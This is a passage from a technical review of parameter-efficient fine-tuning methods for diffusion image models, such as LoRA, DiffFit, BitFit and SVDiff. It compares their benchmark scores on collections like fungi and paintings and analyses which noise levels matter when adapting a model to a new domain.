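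Without g, the module would be another low-rank matrix. With it, the module can respond to one range of inputs and ignore another, so it adds a new computation step to the block. *LiteDiff* (2025) similarly inserts small convolutional modules into each block of an older type of denoiser to move the model to a new domain. *LiteDiff* argues that Textual Inversion and DreamBooth mainly add individual concepts and do not necessarily shift everything the model generates.

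The nonlinear function also prevents the user from merging the module into the existing weights, so the module remains an extra step that takes time. Hu and colleagues measured the delay for two similar designs in the language model GPT-2. The designs slowed the model by 21% and 30% when it processed one short text at a time, but by only 2% to 3% when it processed 32 longer texts at once. An image model processes hundreds of positions at a time, so its delay may be closer to the lower figures, but the delay recurs at every denoising step.

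### Biases and scale factors

Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix and then add a constant, called a bias, to each output. BitFit trains only these biases. Each block of DiT-XL/2 has 17,280 biases. Including the parameters for the new labels and a few thousand biases outside the blocks, BitFit trains 0.61 million parameters in total.

A bias normally shifts a feature by the same amount for every input. But 40% of the biases in a DiT block belong to a layer that converts the label and the noise level into scales, shifts and gates for the rest of the block, so changing them makes some features stronger and others weaker. This may help explain why Xie and colleagues found BitFit to be a good baseline on this model.

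Their own method, DiffFit, adds explicit scale factors. In each block, x stands for the features, c for the label and t for the noise level:

x ← x + γ_1 · attention(x, c, t)

x ← x + γ_2 · feedforward(x, c, t)

γ_1 and γ_2 are lists of 1,152 factors, one per feature, and all start at 1. If training moves a factor to 1.3, the attention layer's contribution to that feature grows by 30%. A factor of 0 removes the contribution altogether. DiffFit also trains the biases, the normalization layers and the label embeddings. In its final version, further factors scale the queries, keys and values inside the attention layer. Xie and colleagues use scale factors only in the first 14 blocks, because adding them to later blocks made the pictures worse. In total, DiffFit trains 0.83 million numbers.

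Attention and feed-forward layers both end by multiplying by a matrix W_0, so the user can absorb DiffFit's scale factors γ into it. The new matrix is diag(γ) W_0, where diag(γ) has the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. DiffFit can therefore rescale all 1,152 output features at once, whereas a rank-8 LoRA update can add only eight patterns. But rescaling leaves each output as the same mixture of inputs, while LoRA can create a few new mixtures.

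DiffFit can do more than brighten things the model already draws. Each block feeds the next through nonlinear functions, so many small adjustments can combine into a large change in the picture. It is harder to establish whether they can combine to produce a particular new object.

### Is a new category a rescaled old one?

Xie and colleagues give a theorem for the case where the diffusion model already generates the source data well and the target data are a linear transformation of the source data, controlled by some true scale factors γ*. Under suitable conditions, training only the scale factors finds values close to γ*, and the adapted model generates images close to the target data.

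The formal version replaces the whole denoising process with a single step by a one-layer network, which turns noise into an image of D numbers. It assumes that each number in a target image is a weighted sum of the numbers in some source image, with γ* as the weights. Given a number of samples on the order of D² log D, the estimated factors γ satisfy, with high probability,

|| γ - γ* || < (4 sqrt(2) η / sqrt(V_min)) || γ* ||

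η limits how far the network's images may be from real source images, and V_min is the smallest variance among the network's outputs. The bound means that the better the base model reproduces its source data, the more accurately training recovers the factors.

If rescaling means multiplying each number in a picture by its own factor, it cannot turn colour photographs into grey chest X-rays. It can change brightness, contrast or tint, but it cannot change the strength of the correlation between two numbers unless it sets one of them to zero. In a grey X-ray, the red, green and blue values at each point are identical and therefore perfectly correlated, which is not true of colour photographs. Similarly, changing the brightness of pictures of spinning tops does not produce the three arms of a fidget spinner.

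The formal assumption uses weighted sums rather than separate factors, which is more flexible but no more realistic. It applies the same weights at every position, so every position in a target image must have the same distribution of values. Chest X-rays don't meet this condition, because their corners are usually darker than the middle. The theorem also requires a lot of data. DiT-XL/2 works on compressed images of 4,096 numbers, for which D² log D is about 140 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Each sample is one number, so this corresponds to about 34,000 images, even if all the numbers in an image were independent.

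Xie and colleagues call the analysis a simple proof of concept and describe their contribution as mainly experimental, which is fair. The factors in DiffFit act on features inside the network, where a linear change is more plausible than in the image. A fungus that is new to the model may share its stalk, colours and damp background with photographs in ImageNet, so adapting to it could mostly mean strengthening some features and weakening others. The theorem doesn't cover changes to these internal features, so only experiments can show how much rescaling them can achieve.

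### Singular values and rotations

DiffFit scales features in the order in which the network happens to store them. SVDiff scales a different set of directions, which it gets from each weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

W_0 = U diag(σ) V^T

The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are directions in the output, and each singular value σ_i determines how strongly the i-th input direction drives the i-th output direction. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SVDiff*, freeze U and V and train a shift δ for the singular values:

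W = U diag(ReLU(σ + δ)) V^T

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The stored file for Stable Diffusion takes 1.7 megabytes, and Han and colleagues report that the method produces personalized pictures similar to DreamBooth's. They also say it uses the full representational power of the weight matrix, but this overstates what it can do, because it can adjust every existing connection between an input direction and an output direction but cannot make a new one.

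The formula for training a singular value, which *Spectrum-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2024) gives, makes this limit precise. If e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for σ_i is

(u_i · e)(v_i · x)

where u_i and v_i are the i-th columns of U and V. Suppose that drawing a spinner requires the third input direction to drive the seventh output direction. No singular value controls that pair. Nor can the user buy more capacity: in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version that *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026) tested, SVDiff reached its maximum at about 0.2 million trained numbers.

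Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies the frozen weight matrix W_0 by a rotation R, so that W = W_0 R. This changes the matrix's input directions but keeps its singular values. R rotates the features in separate blocks, which keeps the number of trained values low but prevents features in different blocks from mixing. BOFT, the "butterfly" version, applies several of these rotations and regroups the features between them. With 1,024 features rotated in pairs, ten rounds are enough for every feature to influence every other feature. This takes 5,120 angles, compared with 523,776 for an unrestricted rotation.

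For one 1,152 × 1,152 matrix, the options are:

| Method | New weight matrix | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | any W | 1,327,104 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | W_0 + BA | 18,432 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | W_0 R | 17,856 |
| DiffFit's scale factors | diag(γ) W_0 | 1,152 |
| SVDiff | U diag(ReLU(σ + δ)) V^T | 1,152 |
| BitFit | W_0, with a new bias | 1,152 |

Rotations are supposed to preserve the knowledge from the original training because they preserve the angles between the rows of the weight matrix. Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tested this reasoning in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* on two language models and on FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a current text-to-image model. They compared OFT and a related method with LoRA and three of its variants, choosing the learning rate separately for each method and repeating each training run three times.

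LoRA preserves nearly the same geometry without any constraint. Li and colleagues explain this mathematically. If a small update points in a random direction, the singular values move by only about 1/√n of the total change, where n is the longer side of the matrix. For a width of 1,152, that is about 3%. In trained language models, they measured 3% to 4% for LoRA and two of its variants. The orthogonal methods had no consistent advantage. Across 28 objects on FLUX.2, LoRA and OFT reproduced the objects about equally well.

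Li and colleagues then reset the singular values of the adapted models to their original values and kept the new directions. At the largest adapter sizes, performance changed by less than one percentage point. Almost everything LoRA had learned was therefore in the directions, which SVDiff does not change. SVDiff can also personalize a model, so there must be more than one way to store a particular cat in the weights. But personalization is an easy test because the model can already draw cats. Neither experiment shows that singular values alone could encode an unfamiliar kind of object.

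### What people train on current models

LoRA is the standard choice. Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, describes it as the most popular training method in its guide, *FLUX.2 [klein] Training*. A typical LoRA file is 10 to 200 megabytes and takes one to three hours to train on a consumer graphics card, while full fine-tuning takes days to weeks. *D-OPSD* (2026) uses rank-64 LoRAs to adapt two current models, FLUX.2-klein and Z-Image-Turbo, to small datasets, but trains all the denoiser's weights for larger ones. Rank 64 is well above the rank of one or two that Hu and colleagues found sufficient for some language tasks.

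Custom Diffusion's choice of layers does not carry over directly to this family. *AnyStyle* (Lai and Wang, 2026) describes FLUX as having 19 "double-stream" blocks followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks. In the single-stream blocks, text and image pass through the same query, key and value matrices, so an adapter there cannot change how the model processes the prompt without also changing how it processes the image.

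Researchers disagree about where to put the LoRA. Lai and Wang adapt the attention layers of single-stream blocks 11 to 38 to teach FLUX a painting style, because they find that earlier blocks mostly handle structure. *FluSplat* (2026), a method for editing three-dimensional scenes, adapts only six of the 57 blocks. In *Diffu-LoRA*, Li and Zhu (2026) choose the layers during training. They give each low-rank component in Stable Diffusion an adjustable gate, train the components on one part of the data and the gates on another, and repeatedly delete the components with the lowest gate values until the adapter is small enough. With four or five photographs of a subject, however, each part contains only two or three, which is little evidence for choosing between layers.

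A standard LoRA applies the same update, BA, at every noise level, but other designs vary it. T-LoRA turns off part of the rank at some levels, according to the survey of related methods in *LoRA-Diffusion* (Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues, 2026). *FeRA* (2025) trains three LoRA modules and routes between them according to the frequencies in the image, from broad shapes to fine detail. Varying the update by noise level is reasonable for new categories, since the denoiser depends most on its source data at high noise.

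There are also variants that change the formula for the update itself. DoRA separates the length of each row of the weight matrix from its direction and trains both:

W = diag(m) N(W_0 + BA)

N scales every row to length 1, and m contains the new lengths. PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's formula but start B and A from the largest or the smallest singular components of W_0. In Li and colleagues' test on a single cat, DoRA's average likeness score was higher than LoRA's at all four adapter sizes, by 0.3 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. DoRA's scores varied by 2 to 4 points between training runs, so most of that difference could be due to chance.

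The same caution applies to many claims of improvement over LoRA. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced light fine-tuning methods and compared those methods with others. Only nine papers clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, and only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options using separate validation data.

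In its guide, Black Forest Labs recommends LoRA for adding a concept and full fine-tuning for specialized domains such as medical imaging. By that advice, a user would train a LoRA for the fidget spinner but update every weight for the chest X-ray. The guide gives no measurements to support the distinction.

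## How well does a model trained on ImageNet learn fungi, birds and paintings?

The benchmark that Xie and colleagues published with DiffFit in 2023 is the closest thing to a standard comparison of light and full fine-tuning. They adapted DiT-XL/2 separately to eight image collections, once with full fine-tuning and once with each of several light methods. Every run lasted 24,000 steps, with 256 images per step. They scored the results by FID, using 50 sampling steps and a guidance weight of 1.5.

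### What the eight collections share with ImageNet

| Collection | Contents | Related ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes | Several dishes, such as pizza and guacamole |
| SUN397 | 108,753 photographs of 397 kinds of scene | A few places, such as barn and volcano |
| DF-20M | Danish fungi, sorted by species | Seven broad kinds, such as agaric and stinkhorn |
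| Caltech-101 | 101 kinds of object, most with about 50 photographs | Many objects, such as accordion and flamingo |
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | Dozens of birds, including the indigo bunting |
| ArtBench-10 | 60,000 artworks in 10 styles | No artistic styles |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 kinds of flower, with 40 to 258 photographs each | Daisy and one orchid |
| Stanford Cars | 16,185 photographs of 196 car models | Broad types, such as minivan and convertible |

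Most of these collections have finer classes for subjects that ImageNet already covers. DiT-XL/2 has a label for "convertible" but none for a particular make, model and year.

The fungi in DF-20M are supposed to be the exception, but fungi in general were not new to the base model. ImageNet's seven fungus classes contain roughly 9,000 photographs, and "agaric" covers gilled mushrooms in general, so the model was trained on many examples of caps, gills and stalks. Xie and colleagues state that DF-20M has no intersection with ImageNet. Huang and Ren (2026), in *Wasserstein-Aware Transfer*, a later study on seven of the eight collections, make the narrower claim that no classes overlap. Neither paper describes a search through the images. DF-20M and ImageNet may well share no photographs or species labels, but a given Danish species is unseen only if it appears in none of those 9,000 photographs.

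Xie and colleagues included ArtBench because its distribution is distinct from ImageNet's. The paintings plainly differ in brushwork and colour, but their subjects, such as people, boats and dogs, are familiar.

### The 2023 scores

DiffFit had the best average FID, 15.39, while training 0.12% of the weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 16.59 and BitFit 16.82. The better of AdaptFormer's two versions averaged 18.70, and LoRA came last at about 81.

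DiffFit beat full fine-tuning on five of the eight collections, but about four fifths of its total lead comes from food and paintings. On the other six collections, the two methods differ by 0.28 points on average, and on fungi they are nearly level, at 17.35 for DiffFit and 17.26 for full fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues report only one score for each method on each collection, with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that either method is better.

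DiffFit's lead on food is also somewhat inflated, because Xie and colleagues used Food-101 to decide where in the network to put its scale factors. They compared the options by FID, and their choices lowered the score from 8.19 to 6.96, the figure used in the benchmark. Averaged over the other datasets, DiffFit's FID is 16.60 and full fine-tuning's is 17.47.

The learning rate matters even more. For full fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues used 0.0001, the rate from DiT's original training. They used ten times that for the light methods, after a search on Food-101 with an early version of DiffFit:

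| Learning rate | DiffFit's FID on Food-101 |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 25.85 |
| 0.0001 | 15.68 |
| 0.0005 | 10.97 |
| 0.001 | 8.19 |
| 0.002 | 8.30 |

Full fine-tuning scored 10.46 on the same collection, so it would have comfortably beaten DiffFit trained at the lower rate of 0.0001. A higher rate makes sense when only a few parameters are trained, and choosing one is not unfair in itself. But Xie and colleagues report no similar search for full fine-tuning, so 16.59 may not be its best possible score.

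### What went wrong with LoRA?

LoRA's average of 81.25 is hard to believe. It scored 164 on flowers, while BitFit scored 20 with about half as many trainable parameters. Xie and colleagues, who were also surprised, point out that LoRA trails other light fine-tuning methods in image classification, and argue that the gap should widen in image generation because the task is harder.

That is less convincing because a larger adapter didn't help. With rank 16 instead of 8, the average was 81.31, and no collection changed by more than 2.5 points. In the same paper, Xie and colleagues used LoRA to personalize Stable Diffusion and found the pictures about as good as those from full fine-tuning or DiffFit.

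The paper doesn't list which parts of the LoRA model were trained, but the parameter counts are consistent with updates to the queries and values plus new label embeddings. If so, the new classes had trainable labels, and missing labels can't explain the failure. Frozen biases probably don't explain it either, because AdaptFormer worked and its parameter count also leaves no room for training the base model's biases.

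Two later studies got much better results from low-rank updates on DiT-XL/2. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *EFDiT*, adapted it to a version of iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species, and to VegFru, a collection of 292 kinds of vegetable and fruit:

| Method | iNaturalist | VegFru |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| LoRA | 10.2 | 14.5 |
| BitFit | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| DiffFit | 10.7 | 15.1 |

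Their LoRA model has 12.56 million trained parameters on iNaturalist. A table of 10,000 labels with 1,152 numbers each would take up 11.52 million of them. The remaining 1.04 million is close to the 1.03 million in Xie and colleagues' rank-8 updates. So what looks like the same adapter gave ordinary results on the same base model.

This does not show that LoRA is better than DiffFit. Wang and colleagues report one learning rate, 0.0001, and DiffFit did badly on food at that rate. They also trained on only two images per step. Over 200,000 steps, that comes to 400,000 images, or about 40 for each of the 10,000 species, which is not much to learn from.

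Quercia, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *1LoRA*, went back to Food-101 and followed Xie and colleagues' settings. Their method is a stripped-down LoRA. Instead of training the matrix A, 1LoRA simply adds up the input features and trains one vector b per layer:

output = W_0 x + b (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_k)

They apply this rank-one update to every linear layer in the model. It had a lower FID than the other light methods they tried, including BitFit and DiffFit. They trained with each method only once, for up to 24 hours, and show the scores only in a chart. They say their base model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, so it may not be the model Xie and colleagues used. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-rank updates are unsuited to generating images.

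The learning rate is a plausible cause. Huang and Ren found that fine-tuning DiT at a larger rate often made the loss explode. A rate of 0.001 suited DiffFit but may have been too high for LoRA. Unstable training would also explain why a higher rank made no difference. But none of these studies tried LoRA at several learning rates on the eight collections, so the cause is still unknown.

Two papers from 2024 list an average of 81.25 for LoRA beside their own results. Both copied that number from Xie and colleagues, so the matching figures in the three papers come from one group's measurements.

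### Smaller batches, different scores

One of those papers, *Diffusion Tuning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2024), introduced a training method called Diff-Tuning and reran two of the older methods for comparison. It kept the 24,000 steps but used far fewer images per step (32 for full fine-tuning and 64 for DiffFit). It compared 10,000 generated images with a test set.

| Collection | Full, 2023 | DiffFit, 2023 | Full, 2024 | DiffFit, 2024 |
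|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10.46 | 6.96 | 10.68 | 7.80 |
| Scenes | 7.96 | 8.55 | 11.01 | 10.36 |
| Fungi | 17.26 | 17.35 | 14.74 | 15.24 |
| Caltech objects | 35.25 | 33.84 | 29.79 | 26.81 |
| Birds | 5.68 | 5.48 | 5.32 | 4.98 |
| Paintings | 25.31 | 20.87 | 20.59 | 16.40 |
| Flowers | 21.05 | 20.18 | 16.67 | 14.02 |
| Cars | 9.79 | 9.90 | 6.04 | 5.81 |
| Reported average | 16.59 | 15.39 | 14.36 | 12.81 |

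(The eight DiffFit scores from 2024 average 12.68, so the reported 12.81 seems to be a small error.)

DiffFit kept its lead and now did best on everything except fungi. However, its batches were twice as large, so it trained on twice as many images as full fine-tuning, which may explain part of its advantage.

Both methods improved on the six smaller collections and got worse on food and scenes, the two largest. The length of training could explain this. With 256 images per step, a run covers 6.1 million images, or about 750 passes through the 8,144 training photographs of cars, compared with 94 passes at 32 per step. The original runs may have overtrained on the small collections, and the shorter runs may have stopped too early on the large ones. A different choice of real images for the FID could also have shifted the scores, so the batch size may not explain all of the change.

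The remaining rows in the 2024 comparison are copied from the 2023 paper, and mixing old scores with new ones is misleading. BitFit was 0.23 points behind full fine-tuning in 2023 but is 2.46 points behind in the 2024 table. The gap grew because full fine-tuning has a new score, while BitFit was not retrained and keeps its old one.

The same group got different results in two studies with apparently the same recipe. In their 2025 paper on Domain Guidance, Zhong and colleagues again fully fine-tuned DiT-XL/2 for 24,000 steps with 32 images per step. Their FID on the Caltech objects fell from 29.79 in 2024 to 23.84, while their FID on scenes rose from 11.01 to 14.13. These changes of about six and three points are larger than the average gap between full fine-tuning and DiffFit in either study.

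The number of sampling steps has an effect of similar size. For scenes, Zhong and colleagues measured an FID of 24.34 with 25 steps, 14.13 with 50, and 10.07 with 100, all with the same adapted model. Other groups have changed the procedure further. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) uses 20,000 training steps with 64 images each and reports the lowest of three FID measurements. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the reliability of any ranking depends on how carefully each method in it was trained under suitable conditions.

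### A different loss reverses the order

*Structure-Guided Adversarial Training of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) is the other paper that reuses the old scores. Ordinary training evaluates each denoised image separately. Yang and colleagues also compare images within a batch. If two photographs of the same mushroom species resemble each other, the denoiser's reconstructions of them should too.

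At each training step, the denoiser estimates the clean version of every noisy image in the batch. A second network turns both the real images and these estimates into feature vectors. Let s_ij be the similarity between real images i and j, and let r_ij be the similarity between their reconstructions. The loss is then

L = denoising loss + (1/t) × average over i and j of (s_ij - r_ij)^2

where the factor 1/t gives the new term more weight at low noise. After a first phase with this loss, the second network begins to train as well, but in the opposite direction. It adjusts its features to make the mismatch as large as possible, while the denoiser tries to make it small. This stops the denoiser from matching only the similarities that are easiest to reproduce.

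With the new loss, the average FID of full fine-tuning fell from 16.59 to 14.15. A light version that trains much the same parts as DiffFit averaged 14.27, compared with DiffFit's 15.39. Full fine-tuning improved about twice as much and scored better than the light version on five of the eight collections. DiffFit's original lead over full fine-tuning was therefore partly due to the training loss.

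The improvement calls for some caution, partly because the new runs had 4,000 extra steps. More importantly, the second network starts out as Inception-v3, the classifier that supplies the features for FID, so the denoiser trains on something close to the features used to score it. Distances based on DINOv2 would show how much of the gain remains with other features, but Yang and colleagues report only FID for these collections.

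In all three studies, full fine-tuning beats the light method on fungi, by 0.09 points in 2023, 0.50 in the rerun and 1.46 with the structure-guided loss. Wang and colleagues scored the fungi in iNaturalist separately and found the same order, with 27.2 for full fine-tuning, 28.4 for LoRA, 29.5 for BitFit and 30.0 for DiffFit (lower is better). On paintings, the light method wins in all three studies, by 1.6 to 4.4 points.

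Different approaches worked better for fungi and paintings, although researchers single out both collections as the furthest from ImageNet, so distance alone doesn't seem to decide which approach works better. The kind of change may matter more. A painting of a boat needs different colours and textures on a familiar shape, and rescaling existing features could supply much of that. Telling hundreds of similar mushrooms apart may require features that the base model never learned. However, the differences between the approaches' results are small, and nobody has tested this explanation.

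### Training only the labels and the noise level

Huang and Ren mention an experiment that goes further than BitFit or DiffFit by fine-tuning only DiT's label embeddings and the small network that encodes the noise level. They call the results "surprisingly strong" but give no score beside that remark, so it is unclear how this approach ranks against the others.

The result is plausible because the label and the noise level set the scales, shifts and gates in every DiT block. New embeddings change those settings but leave the weights that process the image unchanged, much as in Textual Inversion. If this works well on the benchmark collections, the frozen blocks must already be able to produce much of what those collections require.

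It also makes the old LoRA score more surprising. If the inference from the parameter counts is correct, Xie and colleagues' LoRA model had trainable labels and a million other trainable parameters, yet it produced far worse images than methods that change very little of the network.

### How much of this applies to an unseen category?

Strong results on this benchmark suggest that light fine-tuning would work well on a large collection of bird photographs, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work on images of fidget spinners.

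FID doesn't measure whether a model has learned any particular category, because it pools the images from all classes before comparing them with real ones. If an adapted model drew two species of mushroom perfectly but swapped their labels, its FID would be the same as if the labels were correct. A model could also fail completely on one rare species without much effect on its FID. To find out whether a model has learned a new category, researchers would have to generate images of that category and check them, as Samuel and colleagues did when they used a classifier to check images of rare ImageNet classes.

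The collections are also large. Food-101 has 750 training photographs per dish, and ArtBench has 5,000 training images per style. Stanford Cars has about 42 training photographs per car model, which is closer to a realistic number, but the network can learn how headlights, wheels and reflections look from all 8,144 photographs of the 196 models. The 42 photographs of one model only have to show what sets it apart. Someone with 42 photographs of a fidget spinner doesn't have thousands more of similar objects.

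## Which parts of the original training carry over?

An adapted model has the same architecture as its base model, so one can start generating an image and the other can finish it. In *Diffusion Tuning*, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned DiT on a new collection of images, then generated images with the adapted model, using the base model for the last 10% of the denoising steps. The results were as good as those the adapted model generated alone, or slightly better, although the base model had never trained on the new collection. As the base model took over more steps, it eventually began to distort the new objects.

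The small improvement suggests that fine-tuning had damaged something the base model already did well. Zhong and colleagues call the pattern the "chain of forgetting". Most of the original training is worth keeping at low noise, where the denoiser only cleans up details, but at high noise, where it determines what the picture shows, the model has to forget its old subjects and learn the new ones. They report the trend as a single curve and support it with a theorem.

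### The nearest training image

The theorem describes an ideal denoiser, one that gets the lowest possible training loss on a finite set of images x_1 to x_n. For a noisy input x_t, its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the whole training set:

F(x_t) = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2 + ... + p_n x_n

p_i is proportional to exp( - || x_t - sqrt(a) x_i ||^2 / (2(1 - a)) )

Here a is the share of the signal in the blend, written a_t earlier, and p_i is the probability that x_t started out as training image i. At very high noise, a is almost 0 and every p_i is about the same, so the estimate is the average of all the training images. At very low noise, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. If the squared distance in the formula is 1 for one image and 2 for another, the nearer image gets 2.7 times as much weight when 1 - a is 0.5, and about 5 × 10^21 times as much when 1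 - a is 0.01.

The high-noise half of the theorem fits the swap experiment. The average ImageNet photograph differs from the average photograph of a fungus, so the base model's prediction at high noise is wrong for fungi. But the low-noise half, read literally, implies that the experiment should have failed, because an ideal denoiser trained on ImageNet would replace an almost finished image of a mushroom with the closest of its 1.3 million training photographs.

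Zhong and colleagues argue that a larger training set covers more of the space of possible images, so the nearest training image is closer. Dense enough coverage would solve the problem, but no practical training set could provide it. Twenty-one independent yes-or-no features have more combinations than ImageNet has training photographs, and DiT-XL/2 works on grids of 4,096 numbers. The base model must therefore do something more useful than the ideal solution to its training objective, such as learning how edges and textures look in general.

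In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how far trained networks depart from that ideal. They trained one network on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and another on 50,000, and computed the ideal denoiser for the same 1,000. They gave noisy versions of photographs from outside the training sets to both networks and the ideal denoiser. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

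At low noise, nearly all the ideal denoiser's outputs were copies of training photographs. The network trained on the same 1,000 photographs produced almost no copies at low noise, even though 92.2% of the pictures it generated from pure noise were copies. Dodson and colleagues explain that lightly noised training images fill only thin shells around the originals. A new photograph falls outside those shells, where the network was never trained to return a particular image. So the theorem's low-noise limit does not describe real networks, and the swap works because the network can generalise.

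They also ran their own swap experiment. Replacing the other network with the one trained on 50,000 photographs at just the middle noise levels (a ≈ 0.98 down to a ≈ 0.014) reduced copying from 92.2% to zero, and the reverse swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the networks at only the high or only the low levels changed almost nothing, so the features specific to one training set did not enter the pictures at those levels.

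### Agreement at the noisy end

Huang and Ren also conclude that part of the base model is reusable, but they find it at the opposite end of the noise range, where images are noisiest. They compared noisy images from two datasets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another. The distance fell steadily as the noise rose and was negligible near pure noise.

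If a source image and a target image receive the same noise, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and leaves the original difference scaled by sqrt(a). At high noise levels, sqrt(a) is close to zero, so the base model has already trained on inputs that look almost the same as the new ones.

In the first of two tests, Huang and Ren fine-tuned DiT-XL/2 only on noise levels 0 to 600 out of 1,000, leaving out the noisiest 40%. FID improved on five of the seven datasets they used from the standard benchmark, with the largest gain on fungi, where it fell from 15.29 to 13.22. It got worse on food and the Caltech objects. The average fell from 13.69 to 13.36.

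That is a remarkable result for a model that skipped the levels where, according to the chain of forgetting, the most change is needed. However, the model still trained for the same number of steps, so the remaining levels received more training. The network also uses the same weights at every level, so training at the lower levels changed its behaviour at the high levels too.

The second test avoids the shared weights. The unmodified base model ran the first 20 of 50 denoising steps and the adapted model ran the other 30. The pictures still showed the right kinds of car, and the right dishes for foods that are not in ImageNet. Huang and Ren show examples but give no scores, so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

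### A worked example with single numbers

The two findings don't contradict each other because they concern different quantities. In a simple example, each "image" is a single number. The source data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the target data follow N(3,1). The usual blending with noise keeps the variance at a + (1 - a) = 1, where a is the share of the variance that comes from the signal. The noisy source numbers still follow N(0,1), and the noisy target numbers follow N(3 sqrt(a), 1). Their means differ by 3 sqrt(a), the gap that shrinks as noise increases.

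The ideal denoiser follows from a standard identity, which *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out: the best noise estimate is -sqrt(1 - a) times the slope of the log-density at x_t. For data with mean m, that slope is -(x_t - m sqrt(a)), so

ideal noise estimate = sqrt(1 - a) (x_t - m sqrt(a))

ideal clean estimate = sqrt(a) x_t + (1 - a) m

When the source denoiser (m = 0) and the target denoiser (m = 3) receive the same input, their clean estimates differ in magnitude by 3(1 - a) and their noise estimates by 3 sqrt(a(1 - a)).

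| Signal share a | Gap between noisy distributions | Gap between clean estimates | Gap between noise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (low noise) | 2.98 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 (high noise) | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.30 |

Huang and Ren measured the first gap, which is small at high noise. The chain-of-forgetting theorem concerns the second, which is small at low noise. The third is the one that matters for a network that predicts noise, and it is small at both high and low noise and largest in between. At high noise, the two denoisers' estimates of the finished picture differ, but this hardly affects their estimates of the noise because the input contains so little of the picture.

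The same example shows what happens when the base model takes over some of the steps. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, the target denoiser moves each number by 3 times the increase in sqrt(a), while the source denoiser leaves it where it is. On the noise schedule that DiT-XL/2 takes from Ho and colleagues, sqrt(a) rises from almost 0 to 0.16 over the noisiest 40% of steps, to 0.95 over the next 50%, and to 1 over the last 10%. The outcome for the average generated number, which should be 3, is:

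| Steps that the source denoiser runs | Final average |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Noisiest 40% | 2.52 |
| Middle 50% | 0.64 |
| Last 10% | 2.84 |

The example matches the experiments reasonably well. The base model can handle the first or last denoising steps with at most a modest loss in image quality, and the adaptation has to happen mostly in the middle steps. The example doesn't explain why returning the last steps to the base model improved the images. The adapted denoiser must have become worse than the base model at fine detail, which would never happen with an ideal denoiser for the target images.

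Real images also have features that vary on many scales. If both bell curves had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the clean estimates at a = 0.99 would differ by half the distance between the means, compared with 1% in the table. Even a little noise is therefore large compared with the variation in a subtle feature. The texture of a mushroom's gills may be such a feature, in which case a base model that had learned the wrong texture could spoil it in the last few steps.

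Evidence from text-to-image models also suggests that which noise levels matter depends on what has to change. *SPARE* (2026) describes a method that removes a person from a model by training it to draw someone else. The method selected late steps in generation, at lower noise, to replace Angelina Jolie with Jennifer Lopez. For Vin Diesel, who looks very different from Jolie, it selected earlier steps, where the overall structure forms. By the same logic, adapting a model to a new species of bird would require changes at lower noise levels than adapting it to fidget spinners.

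### Two losses for two ends

Zhong and colleagues turned the chain of forgetting into a training method, Diff-Tuning. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates a stock of images. Training then minimises the sum of two losses, with the noise level t rescaled to run from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise:

retention loss = average of (1 - t) || e - f(x_t, t) ||^2 over the generated images

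adaptation loss = average of t || e - f(x_t, t, c) ||^2 over the target images

The first loss is weighted most heavily at low noise, where it keeps training the network on what it could already do, and the second at high noise, where it trains the network on the new subjects. Each training batch draws half its images from each set. The program samples noise levels in proportion to the weights (1 - t) and t, which is more stable than multiplying the losses by those weights.

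In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Diff-Tuning had an average FID of 10.63 on the eight benchmark collections, 26% lower than the 14.36 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues revised these scores to 11.08 and 14.06 in the version they published later that year. They report an improvement of 24.6%, which is the average of the percentage improvements on the eight collections. Calculated from the two average scores, like the 26% above, the improvement is 21%. On the Caltech objects, the improvement fell from 20% to 0.6%, mainly because the score for ordinary fine-tuning was better in the later version.

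On fungi, applying the weighting to only one loss lowered FID from 15.29 to about 14.3, and applying it to both lowered it to 13.64. Yet Huang and Ren got 13.22 from the same starting score by leaving out the noisiest levels, which Diff-Tuning's adaptation loss emphasises. The two methods weight the noise levels in opposite ways, and both beat uniform training on most collections. Judging by the worked example, this may be because each method reduces training on the target images at one end of the noise range, where the ideal noise estimates hardly change, and leaves more for the middle. Training on the middle levels alone would test this directly.

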